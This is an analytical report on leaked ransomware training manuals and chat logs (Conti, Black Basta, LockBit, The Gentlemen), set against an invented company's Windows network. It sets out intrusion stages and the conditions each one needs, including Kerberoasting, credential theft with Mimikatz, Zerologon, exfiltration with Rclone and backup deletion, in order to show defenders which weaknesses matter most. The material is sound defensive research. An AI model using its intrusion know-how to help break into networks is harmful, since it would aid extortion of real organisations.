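# What leaked ransomware manuals and chats show about what intruders depend on

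## How ransomware crews take over a Windows network, and what has been leaked about them

Ransomware is malicious software that locks victims out of their files, usually by encrypting the files, so that criminals can charge for the key. Until about 2017 it mostly hit single computers. Criminals then moved on to whole organisations, where they could demand more, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency. Criminals also began to copy files before encrypting them and to threaten publication, which puts pressure even on victims with good backups.

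To encrypt a whole organisation's systems, people have to break into its network, look around, gain administrator privileges and choose what to destroy. Microsoft's *Ransomware as a service* calls this human-operated ransomware. Since 2021, aggrieved members, hackers and anonymous sources have published training documents, chats and databases from several ransomware groups. We can use these records to examine which tools, misconfigurations and stolen passwords the intruders relied on, and which of those a defender could have taken away. The same question now applies to AI agents (models that choose and carry out actions through tools over many steps), because an agent can follow the same written procedures.

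### Who builds, who breaks in, who gets paid

Most of these attacks use ransomware as a service, which divides the work between an operator and affiliates. The operator writes the encrypting program, handles payments and runs a leak site, a website that names victims and publishes their files. Affiliates break into networks and run the program. Together, the operator and affiliates make up a crew. Crews can also buy from specialists such as access brokers, who sell logins to company networks. Microsoft's *Extortion economics* (2022) reports that some services have more than 50 affiliates, and that affiliates move freely between operators. A separate, less sophisticated market in commodity ransomware still exists, but *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), a study of about 13,500 ransom payments, finds that the service model has dominated since 2019.

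Ransomware crews pay their intruders in different ways. The Gentlemen, a crew that appeared in mid-2025, offers affiliates 90% of each ransom and leaves the operator 10%. Affiliates who worked on a victim together often split the 90%, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). Conti, the best-documented crew, probably paid its intruders a wage instead, according to *Conti Ransomware* (2021), an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, found posts in which a disgruntled member alleged pay of about $1,500. Other criminals called that low, and some remarked that honest work paid better. *Money Over Morals* (2023) estimated salaries for each role from Conti's chats and Bitcoin addresses.

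The roles of operator and affiliate overlap in practice. The administrator of The Gentlemen builds the ransomware and has also personally encrypted at least one victim. Operators also can't count on receiving their share of the ransom. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Azazel, an affiliate of The Gentlemen, set up a private leak site, extorted more than two dozen victims and kept the money.

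*Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, spread over 117 brand names. The ten largest brands accounted for 49% of them, down from 71% in the first quarter, and 42 brands were new. These counts are only indicative, because leak sites leave out victims who paid. With that much turnover, a defender gains little from studying one crew's habits. It is more useful to know what all the crews need from a victim's network, and most of that concerns a single piece of Microsoft software.

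### Accounts, hashes and tickets at Ostrel Pumps

Ostrel Pumps is an invented company with 300 employees, an office and a factory. Its staff work on Windows laptops. A file server holds their documents, a database server runs the order system, and a backup server copies both every night. People working from home connect through a VPN gateway, which is an edge device, meaning an appliance connected directly to the internet.

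Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service, holds Ostrel's accounts and controls who may log in where. According to CISA (2024), it is the most widely used system of its kind in corporate networks. Ostrel runs it on two servers, called domain controllers, and the accounts and machines they manage form the domain. Each employee has a user object in the directory and each machine has a computer object, the terms used in *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises*, a guide by Australia's signals agency (ASD's ACSC) and its allies. Programs can have accounts too, called service accounts, and Ostrel's backup program logs in each night through one named svc-backup. Tomas in accounting has ordinary rights. Ingrid, who runs IT, has a domain administrator account, which can change anything on any machine in the domain.

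The domain controllers store password hashes, which are scrambled forms of the passwords that can't be directly unscrambled. An attacker who copies the hashes can still guess passwords by scrambling likely ones in the same way and checking for a match. On systems that accept NTLM, an older Windows login method that uses the hash itself to prove identity, the attacker may be able to log in with the hash without ever learning the password.

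Kerberos, the newer method, uses tickets. When Tomas logs in, a domain controller issues his laptop a ticket, a piece of encrypted data that proves his identity for some hours. The laptop uses it to get a separate ticket for each service he uses. The domain controller encrypts part of each service ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. Any ordinary user can request a ticket for svc-backup and test password guesses against it offline, where Ostrel's lockout rules do not apply. This attack, called Kerberoasting, works only if the service password is guessable, so a long random one defeats it.

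Ostrel has some faults, none of them exotic:

- A contractor who left two years ago still has a working VPN account, with a reused password and no second factor.
- All laptops share one local administrator password.
- The svc-backup account has a short password from 2017, and somebody once made it a domain administrator to get the backups working.
- Ingrid uses her domain administrator account for everyday repairs on other people's laptops.
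- The backup server belongs to the same domain as everything else.

NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* attributes Active Directory's exposure partly to permissive default settings and complex relationships. When the NSA (2024) joined the Australian-led guide, it warned that control of Active Directory gives intruders privileged access to all the systems and users that Active Directory manages.

### An intrusion from first login to encryption

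An affiliate gets a first foothold by buying the former contractor's VPN password from a broker and logging in. The affiliate chose Ostrel because access to it was for sale, not because it makes pumps. The NCSC found that most crews take whatever access turns up and work out later which victims look profitable, and that missing multi-factor authentication is a common reason they get in. The affiliate could also have got in another way. CISA's list for Conti includes tailored phishing emails, phone calls, fake software, weak remote-desktop passwords and flaws in internet-facing systems. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos' survey of organisations hit in the past year, looked at attacks that began with an exploited flaw, a stolen login or password guessing. Exposed applications and systems were the starting point in 38% of them, and user devices in 30%.

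Next the intruder maps the network. Active Directory normally lets any valid account read most of the directory, because ordinary software relies on that access. So the contractor's login is enough to list Ostrel's servers, administrators and service accounts.

The rest of the attack depends on gaining administrator rights, which an intruder at Ostrel could do in two ways. One is to request a ticket for svc-backup and guess the 2017 password. The other is to take over one laptop and use the shared local password to move to other machines, which is called lateral movement, until reaching one that still has Ingrid's credentials in memory. CISA recorded both Kerberoasting and the theft of hashes and passwords in Conti cases. The order of the stages can vary, because an intruder who guesses the svc-backup password has domain administrator rights almost at once and can leave lateral movement for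 later. Lateral movement can also begin quickly. In Microsoft's data from 2022, the median time from a compromised device to the first lateral movement was one hour and 42 minutes.

Either route ends in domain-wide compromise, meaning the intruder controls an account that can administer every machine in the domain. The intruder then copies the stored password hashes from a domain controller. After that, Ingrid changing her own password won't help, because every account at Ostrel may be compromised.

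The remaining steps are mostly routine work. The intruder copies contracts, payroll and customer files to cloud storage, which Conti's people often did with a free, legitimate file-copying program. Ostrel's backup server accepts any domain administrator, so the intruder then logs in and deletes the backups. Conti's ransomware could also delete the snapshots that Windows keeps locally and stop up to 146 services for security, backup, databases and email. Finally, the intruder encrypts the files, and Ostrel's staff discover the attack on Monday morning. Conti's program used a different key for each file and a public key unique to each victim, so recovering the files required a private key from the crew.

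Defenders might have noticed earlier, but many attacks on Active Directory use its legitimate functions and produce the same log entries as normal work, according to SecurityWeek's report on the Australian-led guide. In almost every incident Microsoft observed, security software was also missing or misconfigured on at least one of the exploited systems.

### Tools, weaknesses and dependencies

An investigator at Ostrel could fill pages listing everything the intruder used, but most of the items would not matter much.

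Intruders depend least on their tools. Conti's affiliates mostly used Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testing defences. *From Conti to The Gentlemen* (Cardiet, 2026) describes how later crews wrote their own replacements and carried on. Blocking a preferred tool delays an intruder and may also cost them money.

A weakness is a fault that the intruder exploits, such as the guessable password on svc-backup. If Ingrid replaces it with a long random one, Kerberoasting that account no longer works. But the shared laptop password still leads to her own credentials, so the intruder uses that route instead. Switching to another route or tool when the first one fails is called substitution. Because of substitution, repairing many faults can leave a network about as easy to take over as before.

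A dependency is a condition in the victim's network that a step of the intrusion cannot succeed without. To encrypt all of Ostrel's servers, the intruder needs an account with administrator rights over many machines, no matter how they got it. Microsoft found that attackers had gained such accounts in nearly all successful ransomware deployments.

Whether a condition is a dependency depends on the step in question. Kerberoasting the svc-backup account depends on its weak password, but the stage "gain administrator rights" does not, because a second route reaches the same stage. A condition is a dependency of a step if removing it makes the step fail even when the intruder tries everything else. Leaked records alone are seldom enough to establish this, since they mostly show the route an intruder took, not the alternatives.

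Whether intruders need control of a Windows domain also depends on their goal, and the two methods described here do not require it. The Silent Ransom Group, whose chats leaked in October 2026, has largely given up encryption. Its callers pose as IT support and talk staff into granting remote access. *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) cites Check Point's view that the group is more a data-extortion business than a conventional ransomware crew. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) warns that this kind of attack on a law firm can involve only one partner's laptop. Azazel, the affiliate who cheated The Gentlemen, got into cloud systems and databases with passwords and keys that developers had left in code repositories.

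Domain takeover is not clearly in decline. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, sees a shift towards data theft without encryption, but Sophos reports that encryption is rising among the victims in its survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders. The two companies draw on different groups of victims. Preventing domain-wide compromise remains the priority where the main concern is a company being unable to operate.

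### The leaked records

Five leaks are most relevant to how ransomware crews take over Windows networks. The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* covered the first on the day it appeared, and Cardiet gives dates for the other four. Black Basta was one of the crews that took Conti's place after it shut down. LockBit, an older rival, relaunched after a police takedown in 2024.

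| Leak | Published | Kind of record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conti manual | August 2021 | 37 text files of instructions for affiliates |
| Conti chats | February 2022 | Internal messages, June 2020 to February 2022 |
| Black Basta chats | February 2025 | 196,045 internal messages, September 2023 to September 2024 |
| LockBit panel | May 2025 | Database behind the affiliates' control panel, December 2024 to April 2025 |
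| The Gentlemen chats | May 2026 | 3,366 internal messages, November 2025 to April 2026 |

None of these leaks is a neutral sample. The person who posted the Conti manual had a grievance over pay and later claimed to have held back the more private material. The Conti chats were leaked in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and whoever published Black Basta's chats objected to the group's attacks on Russian banks. A seller first offered The Gentlemen's data for $10,000, and Check Point Research worked from about 44 megabytes of what was probably a 16-gigabyte data set. Even basic facts can be reported inconsistently. Cardiet puts the Conti chats at roughly 60,000 messages in one place and more than 200,000 in another.

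Each kind of evidence can establish something different. Instructions show what a crew wanted its affiliates to do and how much skill it expected of them, but not whether anyone obeyed. For example, Cisco Talos compared the Conti manual with its own casework and found that the manual had affiliates switch off Microsoft's antivirus by hand, whereas investigators typically saw intruders do it with a script. Working records, meaning chats and databases, are closer to daily practice, though people brag in them. According to *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026), the Silent Ransom Group's archive mixes real extortion with abandoned plans and violent fantasies, and outsiders could corroborate only parts of it, for instance by tying payment addresses to known cases. Incident investigations establish what happened on one network, as far as the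 logs survive, but they overrepresent victims who called in an investigator. Reasoning about countermeasures can show that a step must fail once a condition is gone, but it is harder to work out whether the intruder had another route. Experiments with AI agents can test this by removing the condition and running the agent again, though on an artificial network that may have no defenders. Field cases, meaning real intrusions in which somebody used AI, involve actual victims and defences, but nobody can rerun them without the AI to see what difference it made.

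## The 2021 Conti manual: what affiliates were told to do

On 5 August 2021, someone using the name m1Geelka posted an archive on XSS, a Russian-language crime forum. The archive's name translates roughly as "Manuals for hard workers and software", according to The Record, and Threatpost put its size at 113 megabytes. It held 37 text files and several programs, including a copy of Cobalt Strike that Cisco Talos believed was pirated. m1Geelka also spammed the forum with screenshots of the addresses from which Conti controlled hacked machines.

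The quarrel was about money, but accounts differ. m1Geelka had answered an advertisement for "pentesters", according to Redscan's *Key Insights from the Conti Ransomware Playbook Leak*. Pentesters, or penetration testers, are people whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, but Conti used the word for its own intruders. Every account mentions $1,500. ThreatDown's *Ransomware turncoat leaks Conti data, lifts the lid on the ransomware business* cites an observer who described it as a salary, with a percentage of the ransoms on top and weekends off. Dark Reading's *Translated Ransomware Playbook Gives Rare Insight into Gang's Operation* describes it as the payment for one attack. Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents* also calls it the advertised starting salary, but adds that m1Geelka said Conti normally charged affiliates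 $1,500 for the training package. Cisco Talos understood m1Geelka to be claiming not to have been paid at all. The translation of the original post that ThreatDown quotes is too garbled to show which account is right.

In every version, m1Geelka was near the bottom of the organisation. Cisco Talos describes a young, lower-level member who claimed to be interested in IT but not to be a pentester. The archive is therefore probably the material that Conti gave to junior members.

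m1Geelka's own story kept changing. The leak was revenge, and then it was an attempt to understand Conti better. ThreatDown reports at second hand that m1Geelka later denied ever having been an affiliate and said the files were already public. By then the forum's administrators had deleted the post and banned its author.

Evidence from sources other than m1Geelka suggests that the manual is genuine. Vitali Kremez, a security researcher who was following Conti at the time, told reporters that the contents matched the group's active cases. CISA identified the four server addresses in the leak as ones that Conti had used. The best evidence came half a year later, when somebody else, with a different motive, leaked Conti's chats and an internal forum. eSentire, a security company, found a page there on hunting for administrators that appeared identical to the guide in the 2021 archive.

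### The translation and the sources behind the text

Most early readers relied on machine translation, including FortiGuard Labs for its quick assessment, *Conti Ransomware Operational Procedures and Associated Files Leaked to Web*. Cisco Talos had native speakers translate the whole set because the machine versions had missed details and garbled some passages.

The translators found many grammatical mistakes, which suggested that Conti's writers had worked in a hurry. Some odd word choices could have come from machine-translated English documents or from bad writing. Some sample output was in French and had probably come from an attack on French companies. The manual also referred to team leads, chats and conferences, so its readers evidently had colleagues to ask.

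Much of the content came from outside Conti. The manual draws on various open sources and relies heavily on an existing Russian-language guide to attacking Active Directory, which Cisco Talos found and also translated. Redscan traced some of the scripts for detecting antivirus software to public code repositories, where legitimate security testers had put them. The compilation was still fairly recent, since it covers PrintNightmare, a Windows flaw that had become public only that summer.

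The Record judged on the first day that researchers would find nothing groundbreaking in the files, which described basic techniques that ransomware crews had used for years. If Conti copied its procedures from public texts, other intruders probably depend on the same weaknesses.

### From an ordinary login to administrator rights

The manual starts roughly at the point where a break-in has already succeeded. According to Tapkan's *The Conti Playbook Leak*, Conti obtained the initial access and then handed the rest of the work to affiliates. In *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features*, Hirano and Kobayashi (2025) mapped the manual's procedures onto ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the research organisation MITRE. Their mapping begins with phishing, bought credentials and exposed VPN devices, but The Record's list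 of the guides in the archive includes nothing on phishing.

The material is a folder of separate files, so analysts have partly reconstructed the order of the steps, though the broad sequence is not in dispute. For instance, ReliaQuest's *How the Conti Ransomware Gang Orchestrated Their Attacks* puts the search for administrators after privilege escalation, and Redscan describes affiliates removing antivirus software before they look for passwords.

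**Sizing up the victim.** The manual tells affiliates to start by looking up the company's revenue in search engines and business directories, checking several sources to get an accurate number. ThreatDown notes that this advice appears in a file about what to do after getting in, and concludes that the attackers went after companies that were vulnerable rather than ones they had chosen in advance. Krebs on Security (2022), however, found that Conti concentrated on companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Both can be true, since the NCSC found that most crews take whatever access they can get and judge its value afterwards. According to ReliaQuest, the revenue figure also helped to set the ransom. Changes to a company's network can't stop attackers from looking up its revenue or using it to set a ransom.

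**Mapping Active Directory.** Affiliates mainly use AdFind, a free program for querying the directory, along with utilities that come with Windows. They look for domain controllers and the various kinds of administrator, and they count the domains. The size of the network largely determines what they do next. The mapping requires one valid account, such as the departed contractor's at Ostrel Pumps, and a directory that every account can read, as is usual.

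Affiliates also list shared folders, looking especially for names related to finance, accounting, IT, clients and projects. An intruder can take material for extortion from any folder the stolen account can read, and can encrypt any folder the account can also write to. Companies very often give whole departments access to folders that only a few people use, which gives the intruder more to steal and encrypt.

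**Hunting for administrators.** An affiliate first has to identify the administrators, using group membership, job titles, departments and the free-text comments that IT staff attach to accounts. According to Cisco Talos, Conti's writers considered this especially easy in American and European networks, where comments commonly state people's roles. When the directory doesn't reveal enough, affiliates turn to LinkedIn. Deleting the comments at Ostrel would therefore slow an intruder down a little, but it wouldn't hide Ingrid, whose LinkedIn profile presumably says that she runs IT.

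Then the affiliate finds the machine where the administrator is logged in and searches its files. In the passage ReliaQuest quotes, the manual tells affiliates to look at everything "through the eyes of the admin" and find out where administrators keep their passwords. Affiliates look for password databases, spreadsheets, saved browser logins and mailboxes. An administrator's browser can also show where the backups and virtual servers are.

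An affiliate can identify Ingrid with just an ordinary account, but needs rights on her machine to read her files over the network. This is probably why ReliaQuest places the hunt after privilege escalation. The affiliate also needs Ingrid to have left something useful there. If she does her administrative work on a separate machine that ordinary accounts can't reach, knowing her name and job title is of little use.

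**Collecting credentials.** Conti's writers offer several methods, and each one needs a different fault.

Mimikatz extracts passwords, hashes and tickets from a Windows machine's memory. The affiliate needs administrator rights on that machine, and somebody with greater rights must have used the machine. Ingrid meets the second condition every time she repairs a laptop from her domain administrator account. A stolen hash is most useful where machines share a local administrator password, as Ostrel's laptops do.

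FortiGuard Labs found Kerberoasting in the manual, as did Hirano and Kobayashi. The technique needs a service account with a guessable password. ReliaQuest names Rubeus, a free program, as one of the tools for it.

If those methods fail, affiliates can guess passwords using a supplied list. ReliaQuest observes that many of the guesses follow patterns that satisfy a company's complexity rules. Guessing also requires a domain that does not lock accounts after repeated failures. The manual states this condition and tells affiliates to check the lockout policy before deciding whether guessing is worthwhile. For most of the other steps, a reader has to infer the condition from how the technique works.

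The second part of Redscan's *Key Insights from the Conti Ransomware Playbook Leak* expects Conti's intruders to look for passwords stored in plain text first and to use Mimikatz only if that fails. Intruders don't need an attack to get a password from a spreadsheet, and installing patches doesn't remove it.

CISA lists three Windows vulnerabilities from the manual that affiliates could use to raise their privileges on unpatched systems. The three differ a good deal in what an intruder needs to exploit them and what the intruder gains.

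EternalBlue exploits a flaw in an old version of SMB, the protocol that Windows machines use to share files. It lets an intruder take control of a vulnerable machine over the network. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2017, four years before the leak. Redscan takes the manual's lesson on EternalBlue as a sign that Conti was still having success with it, although a text compiled from older manuals would probably include such a lesson anyway.

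PrintNightmare is a vulnerability in the Windows service that manages printing. According to Tapkan, it lets an ordinary user on an unpatched machine become a local administrator. An affiliate must already have a working account to exploit it, but doing so provides the local administrator rights that Mimikatz requires.

Zerologon is the most dangerous of the three. The flaw is in Netlogon, the mechanism Windows machines use to prove their identity to a domain controller. FortiGuard Labs explains that an intruder needs no account to exploit it, only a connection to an unpatched domain controller. Exploiting it gives the intruder control of the domain, and Redscan notes that it lets them skip large parts of the attack.

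If Ostrel had never patched its two domain controllers against Zerologon, an affiliate with a foothold on Tomas's laptop in accounting could have taken over the domain without the svc-backup password, Ingrid's sessions or the shared local password. Better account hygiene would not have prevented this. But a fix had been available since August 2020, and installing it would have closed the route. The affiliate would then have had to go back to looking for passwords, a slower method that takes up most of the manual. Zerologon was the quickest route to domain takeover while companies left it unpatched, but takeover never depended on it in the sense used here.

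### From administrator rights to encryption

**Moving to servers and backups.** Once an affiliate has a powerful enough account, they can move through the network mostly with Windows' own remote administration functions. ReliaQuest notes that some networks need hardly any lateral movement after this, because the affiliate can do everything from one machine. Other networks have separate areas that the affiliate must reach one by one. The archive also includes a guide to copying the password hashes from a domain controller, which requires administrator rights on that server.

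To find the backups, affiliates use NetScan, a network scanner that reports each machine's operating system, disk size and role. They particularly target network storage devices, which hold backups at many companies. For devices that don't accept a stolen Windows account, the archive includes RouterScan, which, according to Redscan, tries known flaws and then guesses the login. So an affiliate can reach the backups if they accept domain accounts, as Ostrel's do, or sit on a reachable device with old software or a weak password. Taking the backup server out of the domain removes only the first condition.

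**Switching off protection.** The archive contains scripts for disabling many common antivirus products. It also includes GMER, an old program for finding hidden malware, which intruders use to locate and stop security software. The intruder needs administrator rights on the machine, and the security software must be one that a local administrator can stop. According to ReliaQuest, an affiliate who controls the domain may use a central policy to disable protection on many machines at once before encryption.

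The manual warned affiliates that disabling familiar services could make detection more likely. An intruder who has to switch off security software gives the defender a chance to notice, if someone is watching for software that stops reporting.

To keep access to victims' machines, Conti had its affiliates install AnyDesk and Atera, commercial products that IT departments use to control computers remotely. Kremez explained that if a defender finds and removes Cobalt Strike, the obvious attack tool, the intruder can return through Atera, which looks like part of the company's IT support. He confirmed seeing Atera in Conti cases before the ransomware ran.

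Hirano and Kobayashi say the intruder installs AnyDesk as soon as they have administrator rights, while Tapkan says this happens after the affiliate has obtained passwords from the domain controller. Either way, the intruder needs the right to install software and a network that lets unapproved remote-support programs connect to the internet. ReliaQuest counts about ten other ways of keeping access in the leaked materials, most of them using ordinary Windows features, so a ban on AnyDesk is reasonable but would not have stopped affiliates from keeping access.

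**Copying data out.** Affiliates open an account with Mega, a commercial cloud storage service, pay for it in cryptocurrency and use Rclone to send the files there. They then move the data to a dedicated server and search it for financial and insurance documents. A cyber-insurance policy is especially valuable because the crew can use it to estimate how much the victim is able to pay.

This is the one part of the manual that outsiders have rebuilt in a published experiment. Hirano and Kobayashi followed its description to send data from a Windows 10 test machine to Mega. They were testing a detection method that works beneath the operating system, where an intruder with administrator rights can't easily interfere. Adding network measurements improved their detection score for data theft by 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. The instructions were evidently complete enough to reproduce. However,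 the researchers didn't need to gain control of a domain, and copying files with a legitimate program is among the easiest things in the manual. It requires read access to the files and a network that allows large uploads to outside storage.

**Encrypting.** In the last stage, the affiliate places the ransomware where all machines can reach it, such as on a domain controller, and runs it on as many as possible. The manual advises starting with the systems that matter most to daily business. The affiliate shuts down virtual machines and other programs that hold files open, then logs in to a few machines by hand to check whether the encryption worked. All this requires an account with administrator rights across most of the network. Redscan concludes that the late stages rely heavily on such accounts, whereas the amount of material on lateral movement and privileges suggests that intruders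 had to be most flexible in those stages.

### Steps, conditions and alternatives

The table sets each step beside the condition it needs and the options that remain if a defender removes that condition.

| Step | Tools in the leaked material | Condition the step needs | What is left without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up revenue | Search engines, business directories | None in the victim's network | Not applicable |
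| Map the directory | AdFind, Windows utilities | One valid account and a directory open to all users | A partial picture from network scans |
| Identify administrators | AdFind, LinkedIn | Readable groups, job titles or account comments | Public profiles |
| Search administrators' files | SharpView, to find their machines | Rights on those machines, and passwords kept in files or browsers | The other ways of getting credentials |
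| Take credentials from memory | Mimikatz | Local administrator rights on a machine that a more privileged person has used | Kerberoasting, guessing, stored passwords |
| Kerberoasting | Rubeus | A service account with a guessable password | Memory, guessing, stored passwords |
| Guess passwords | Scripts and a password list | Predictable passwords and no effective lockout | Memory, Kerberoasting, stored passwords |
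| Raise privileges through a flaw | Exploits for EternalBlue, PrintNightmare and Zerologon | A reachable machine without the relevant patch | Stolen credentials, other misconfigurations |
| Reach servers and backups | Windows remote administration, NetScan, RouterScan | An account the servers accept, and a network path to them | Flaws or weak passwords on storage devices |
| Switch off protection | Scripts, GMER | Administrator rights and software that an administrator can stop | Working with the protection still running |
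| Keep access | AnyDesk, Atera | Rights to install software, and open outbound connections | Ordinary Windows features |
| Copy data out | Rclone, Mega | Read access to files and uploads to outside storage | Other storage services |
| Encrypt the network | Conti's ransomware, spread from a central server | Administrator rights over most machines | Only the machines and folders that the account can change |

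Some rows have stronger evidence than others. CISA ties the three flaws directly to the manual, but its technique mapping covers Conti attacks in general, so a technique listed there may not have been in the leaked files. Hirano and Kobayashi drew their mapping from the manual, which makes it better evidence for Kerberoasting, Mimikatz, NetScan, the remote-support programs and Rclone. Cisco Talos's write-up confirms the directory searches, the use of account comments, GMER and Zerologon.

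Most rows have an entry in the last column, so affiliates following the manual had plenty of room to substitute. The exception is the bottom row, broad administrator rights. Without them, an intruder can still encrypt some folders and steal some files, which may seriously harm the victim, but cannot encrypt the whole Windows network by the method Conti taught.

The last column lists only the alternatives that analysts found in the leaked material, and an experienced intruder will know others.

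### Limits of a training manual as evidence

The Conti manual taught new affiliates how to find an employee's job title and what to do with a weak service account password. Presumably these techniques worked often enough to be worth writing down, or copying from elsewhere.

The published analyses give no success rates for the manual's techniques, and the emphasis a technique receives is a poor guide to how often it worked. According to Redscan, Conti's writers boast about how effective PrintNightmare is, but the flaw had been public for only a few weeks. The manual may include EternalBlue because it still opened many networks, or because nobody had removed it. Lateral movement may take up a large share of the manual because affiliates spent most of their time on it, or because it is harder to explain than uploading files.

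We also can't tell from the manual what Conti's best people did. Experts seldom need written instructions for routine work, and they may use methods they would not share with a recruit. Cisco Talos found several tools in the documents that its investigators had not seen in ransomware cases, including SharpView and SharpChrome, which extracts logins saved in the Chrome browser. Affiliates may have used these tools on other victims, or hardly used them at all.

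According to Flashpoint, m1Geelka claimed to have leaked less than 30% of the content and held back files that could endanger future operations. Cisco Talos reports a somewhat different explanation, that m1Geelka released only material that antivirus software could detect, out of respect for the work of Conti's programmers. Neither claim can be verified, and m1Geelka had reason to play down the damage after just being banned from a forum for disclosing too much. Tapkan notes that a larger archive with training videos surfaced soon afterwards, so the first leak was incomplete.

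If the explanation about antivirus is true, the leak would contain mostly well-known, easily recognised tools, and Conti would look more dependent on them than it was. This bias is less serious for conclusions about conditions in the victim's network. A private tool that antivirus software can't recognise might replace Mimikatz, but it would still need a useful credential in the machine's memory. We can't treat a technique's absence from the manual as evidence that Conti didn't use it.

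### Could a beginner take over a large company with it?

After translating the manual, Cisco Talos concluded that people very new to this kind of crime could follow it to compromise a major enterprise network. Azim Khodjibaev, a Talos researcher, told Dark Reading that the effort to make everything easy showed a business model that relied on the number of participants. Kremez thought the leak would let new ransomware intruders improve their skills step by step.

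The manual's instructions are detailed, the tools are ready-made, and a beginner can use Zerologon without understanding why it works. In 2021, an intruder with a foothold on a network with an unpatched domain controller needed to do very little more to control the domain. Ostrel, which has a 2017 password on an account that administers the domain, would not have been much harder to take over. m1Geelka's position also suggests that Conti did recruit people without much expertise.

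But the manual was only part of what an affiliate received. Conti also supplied the control servers, the ransomware and, if Tapkan is right about the division of labour, access to the victim's network. The manual's references to team leads and chats imply that a confused affiliate could ask for help. A beginner who only downloaded the archive would have had the tools but none of this support. The claim about beginners is therefore more convincing for a novice employed by Conti than for one working alone from the 37 text files.

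The instructions also leave many decisions to the affiliate, who must choose a way of keeping access that suits the victim's environment, judge which administrator is worth pursuing, and recognise when the next action is likely to raise an alarm. ReliaQuest describes the final search for administrators and backups as one of the riskiest phases, when detection could still make the whole operation fail. I expect experience to matter most at these points, and a list of alternatives helps only someone who can tell why the first attempt failed.

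No one appears to have tested the claim by giving the manual to beginners and counting how many succeeded. Nor can we tell from m1Geelka's complaint about pay whether m1Geelka ever took over a network, or who helped. Judging by the text, a beginner with support could plausibly have taken over a large company's network if one of the short routes had been left open. The manual gives much less reason to think a beginner could have done so at a company that had patched its domain controllers, kept its administrators' credentials off ordinary machines and had someone reading the alerts.

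## Chat logs and databases: what crews did from day to day

The four leaks that followed the Conti manual came from crews at work. The three that contain chats have their own bias, because people write to colleagues mainly when they need something. An affiliate who guessed a service account's password on the first try had little reason to mention it, while a login that kept failing could lead to dozens of messages.

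### Conti

Published counts of the Conti chats differ because Conti ran two chat servers and the leaker released the logs in several files. *Money Over Morals* counted 168,624 messages from the first server, which ran Jabber, and 88,110 from the second, which ran an office chat program called Rocket.Chat, for a total of 256,734. The Jabber logs came in two files, and Cardiet's figure of 60,000 messages probably covers only one of them. Cardiet also gives a figure of more than 200,000 Jabber messages, which makes sense only if it includes Rocket.Chat.

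Researchers have mostly studied the Jabber logs. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) used a copy with 168,740 messages and 450 user names, running from 21 June 2020 to 2 March 2022. That copy has no messages from 16 November 2020 to 29 January 2021. Gaps in the logs coincide with police action against Conti, and *Money Over Morals* gives this as one reason to trust the logs.

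The traffic was very uneven. The median sender wrote five messages to a given colleague over the whole period, but the busiest link carried 6,601. Cornell and colleagues also found four periods with different patterns of contact, so a single diagram of who worked with whom would mix several versions of the organisation. Within each period, the busiest members appeared early, while minor participants kept appearing until the end. A short sample of a crew's chats therefore tends to include the core members but miss many of the minor ones.

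Many of the messages had nothing to do with breaking into networks. Ruellan, in *Conti Inc*, used machine learning to sort them into five topics, including business, management and customer service, and found that only 4% of members kept to a specialised subject. But the people who carried out intrusions had their own team. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* reports that this team took over once somebody had provided access to a victim's machine. The manual starts at the same point.

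The chats show that the manual's simple instructions rested on research by other people in the crew, which affiliates reading it would hardly have suspected. Cardiet describes Conti's leader asking for a program to find SonicWall devices with a certain flaw, and a colleague delivering one. SonicWall makes firewalls and VPN gateways, and Conti bought some, new and refurbished, to study. In 2021 Conti used a French shell company to buy a licensed endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which is security software that monitors machines for hostile behaviour. It paid about €14,800 so that its programmers could test malware against the product.

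At least some of Conti's intruders apparently received a share of the ransoms, perhaps on top of a salary, as the observer of m1Geelka's case believed. *Money Over Morals* examined 32 Bitcoin addresses that had received Conti ransoms. At 17 of them, somebody had immediately split the money in two by exact percentages, most often with 20% going to Conti.

### Black Basta

Black Basta's 196,045 messages run from 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024, without the long early gap of the Conti logs. *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that analysts at the security company Intel 471 could not substantiate the attacks on Russian banks that supposedly provoked the leak. *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*, in Security Affairs, quotes the malware archivists vx-underground, who found that the Russian slang made accurate translation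 hard.

These chats contain much more about how intruders got in. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, searched them for CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, and found 62 (*Exposing CVEs from Black Bastas' Chats*). VulnCheck had evidence of real attacks using 53 of them, and 44 were in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Leaked ransomware chat logs offer unique insights into attack methodologies* (2025) dates the analysis to 24 February 2025.

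The count reflects what VulnCheck knew in February 2025, up to 17 months after the messages. Some of the 53 flaws may have joined the list only after the crew discussed them, or even because crews like Black Basta used them. Garrity found members discussing new flaws in many products within days of the vendor's advisory. But some of the older flaws came up as part of a list of the ten most exploited vulnerabilities of 2022, which is weak evidence that the crew was using them. The figures therefore support the view that Black Basta preferred flaws with ready-made exploits, but don't show that it waited for other criminals to exploit them first.

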